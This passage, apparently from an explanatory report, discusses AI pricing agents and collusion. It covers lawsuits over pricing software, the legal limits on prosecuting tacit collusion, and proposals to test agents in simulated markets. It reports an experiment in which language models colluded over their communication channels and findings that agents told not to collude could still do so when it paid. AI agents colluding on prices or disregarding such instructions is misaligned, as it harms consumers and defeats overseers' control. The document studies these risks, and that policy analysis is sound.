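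Software that several competitors share is harder to judge. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes pricing software for owners of rental housing. Hotel operators in Las Vegas faced a similar suit over another program. The plaintiffs argued that the software helped competitors coordinate on higher prices, in effect organising a cartel.

If pricing agents separately learn to avoid price cuts, there is no agreement for investigators to find. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries. US prosecutors still expect firms to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This warning gives firms a reason to examine their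 agents, but it does not make independently chosen high prices illegal.

Collusion between agents that can talk to one another might be easier to prosecute, since their messages can be evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded using the communication channels available to them.

In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered two changes to the law if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. Firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and the law might also cover software suppliers. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high.

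The experiments by Fish and colleagues show that such tests are possible with language models, because a researcher can replay a market from any point. But an authority would have to test each model with the seller's actual instructions, since a few words in them can change the prices the model sets. A test for punishment would also miss strategies that keep prices high without threats.

Fixed times for price changes might help too. If fuel stations could change their prices only once a day, a station that cut its price could win customers for a whole day before its rival responded. The fuel study gives a reason to consider such a rule but does not show whether it would work.

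Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments with language models in which instructing agents not to collude could fail when collusion was profitable, while outside rules enforced during trading could reduce it. Such enforcement is a market-level intervention and would need an authority that can observe the agents' behaviour and impose penalties while they trade.

### An economy partly separate from the human one

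Tomašev and colleagues propose a larger change, in which agents would trade in a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked markets partly separate from the human economy. Its *permeability* is how much events inside and outside it affect each other. They expect that, without deliberate planning, agents will join existing markets, and a crash among agents could then spread to people's jobs and savings.

One way to limit this would be a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. If two travellers' agents wanted the same hotel room on the same night, they would bid for it in the agent currency, and the agent that gave way would receive a payment it could use for another request. If a fault later made the currency worthless, a household that had exchanged €50 for it would lose that €50 but not the money in its bank account.

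This protection shrinks as more business moves into the agents' markets. A hotel that earns most of its income in the agent currency could go bankrupt in a crash, and its staff would lose their jobs. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the separation can only be partial, since an economy with no connection to the outside would be useless. A separate currency also would not prevent false advertising or high prices, because two sellers can avoid undercutting each other in any currency.

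The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Tomašev and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010 as a warning about fast, connected markets, but the crash did not test whether a separate economy would contain the damage. Agents' owners could also move from a restricted market to an open one, as sellers did during the crash when one exchange slowed trading. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single participant controls how permeable the agents' economy is. A firm that kept its agents inside while its rivals traded freely outside might lose business, so maintaining the boundary would probably require a rule that binds all firms.
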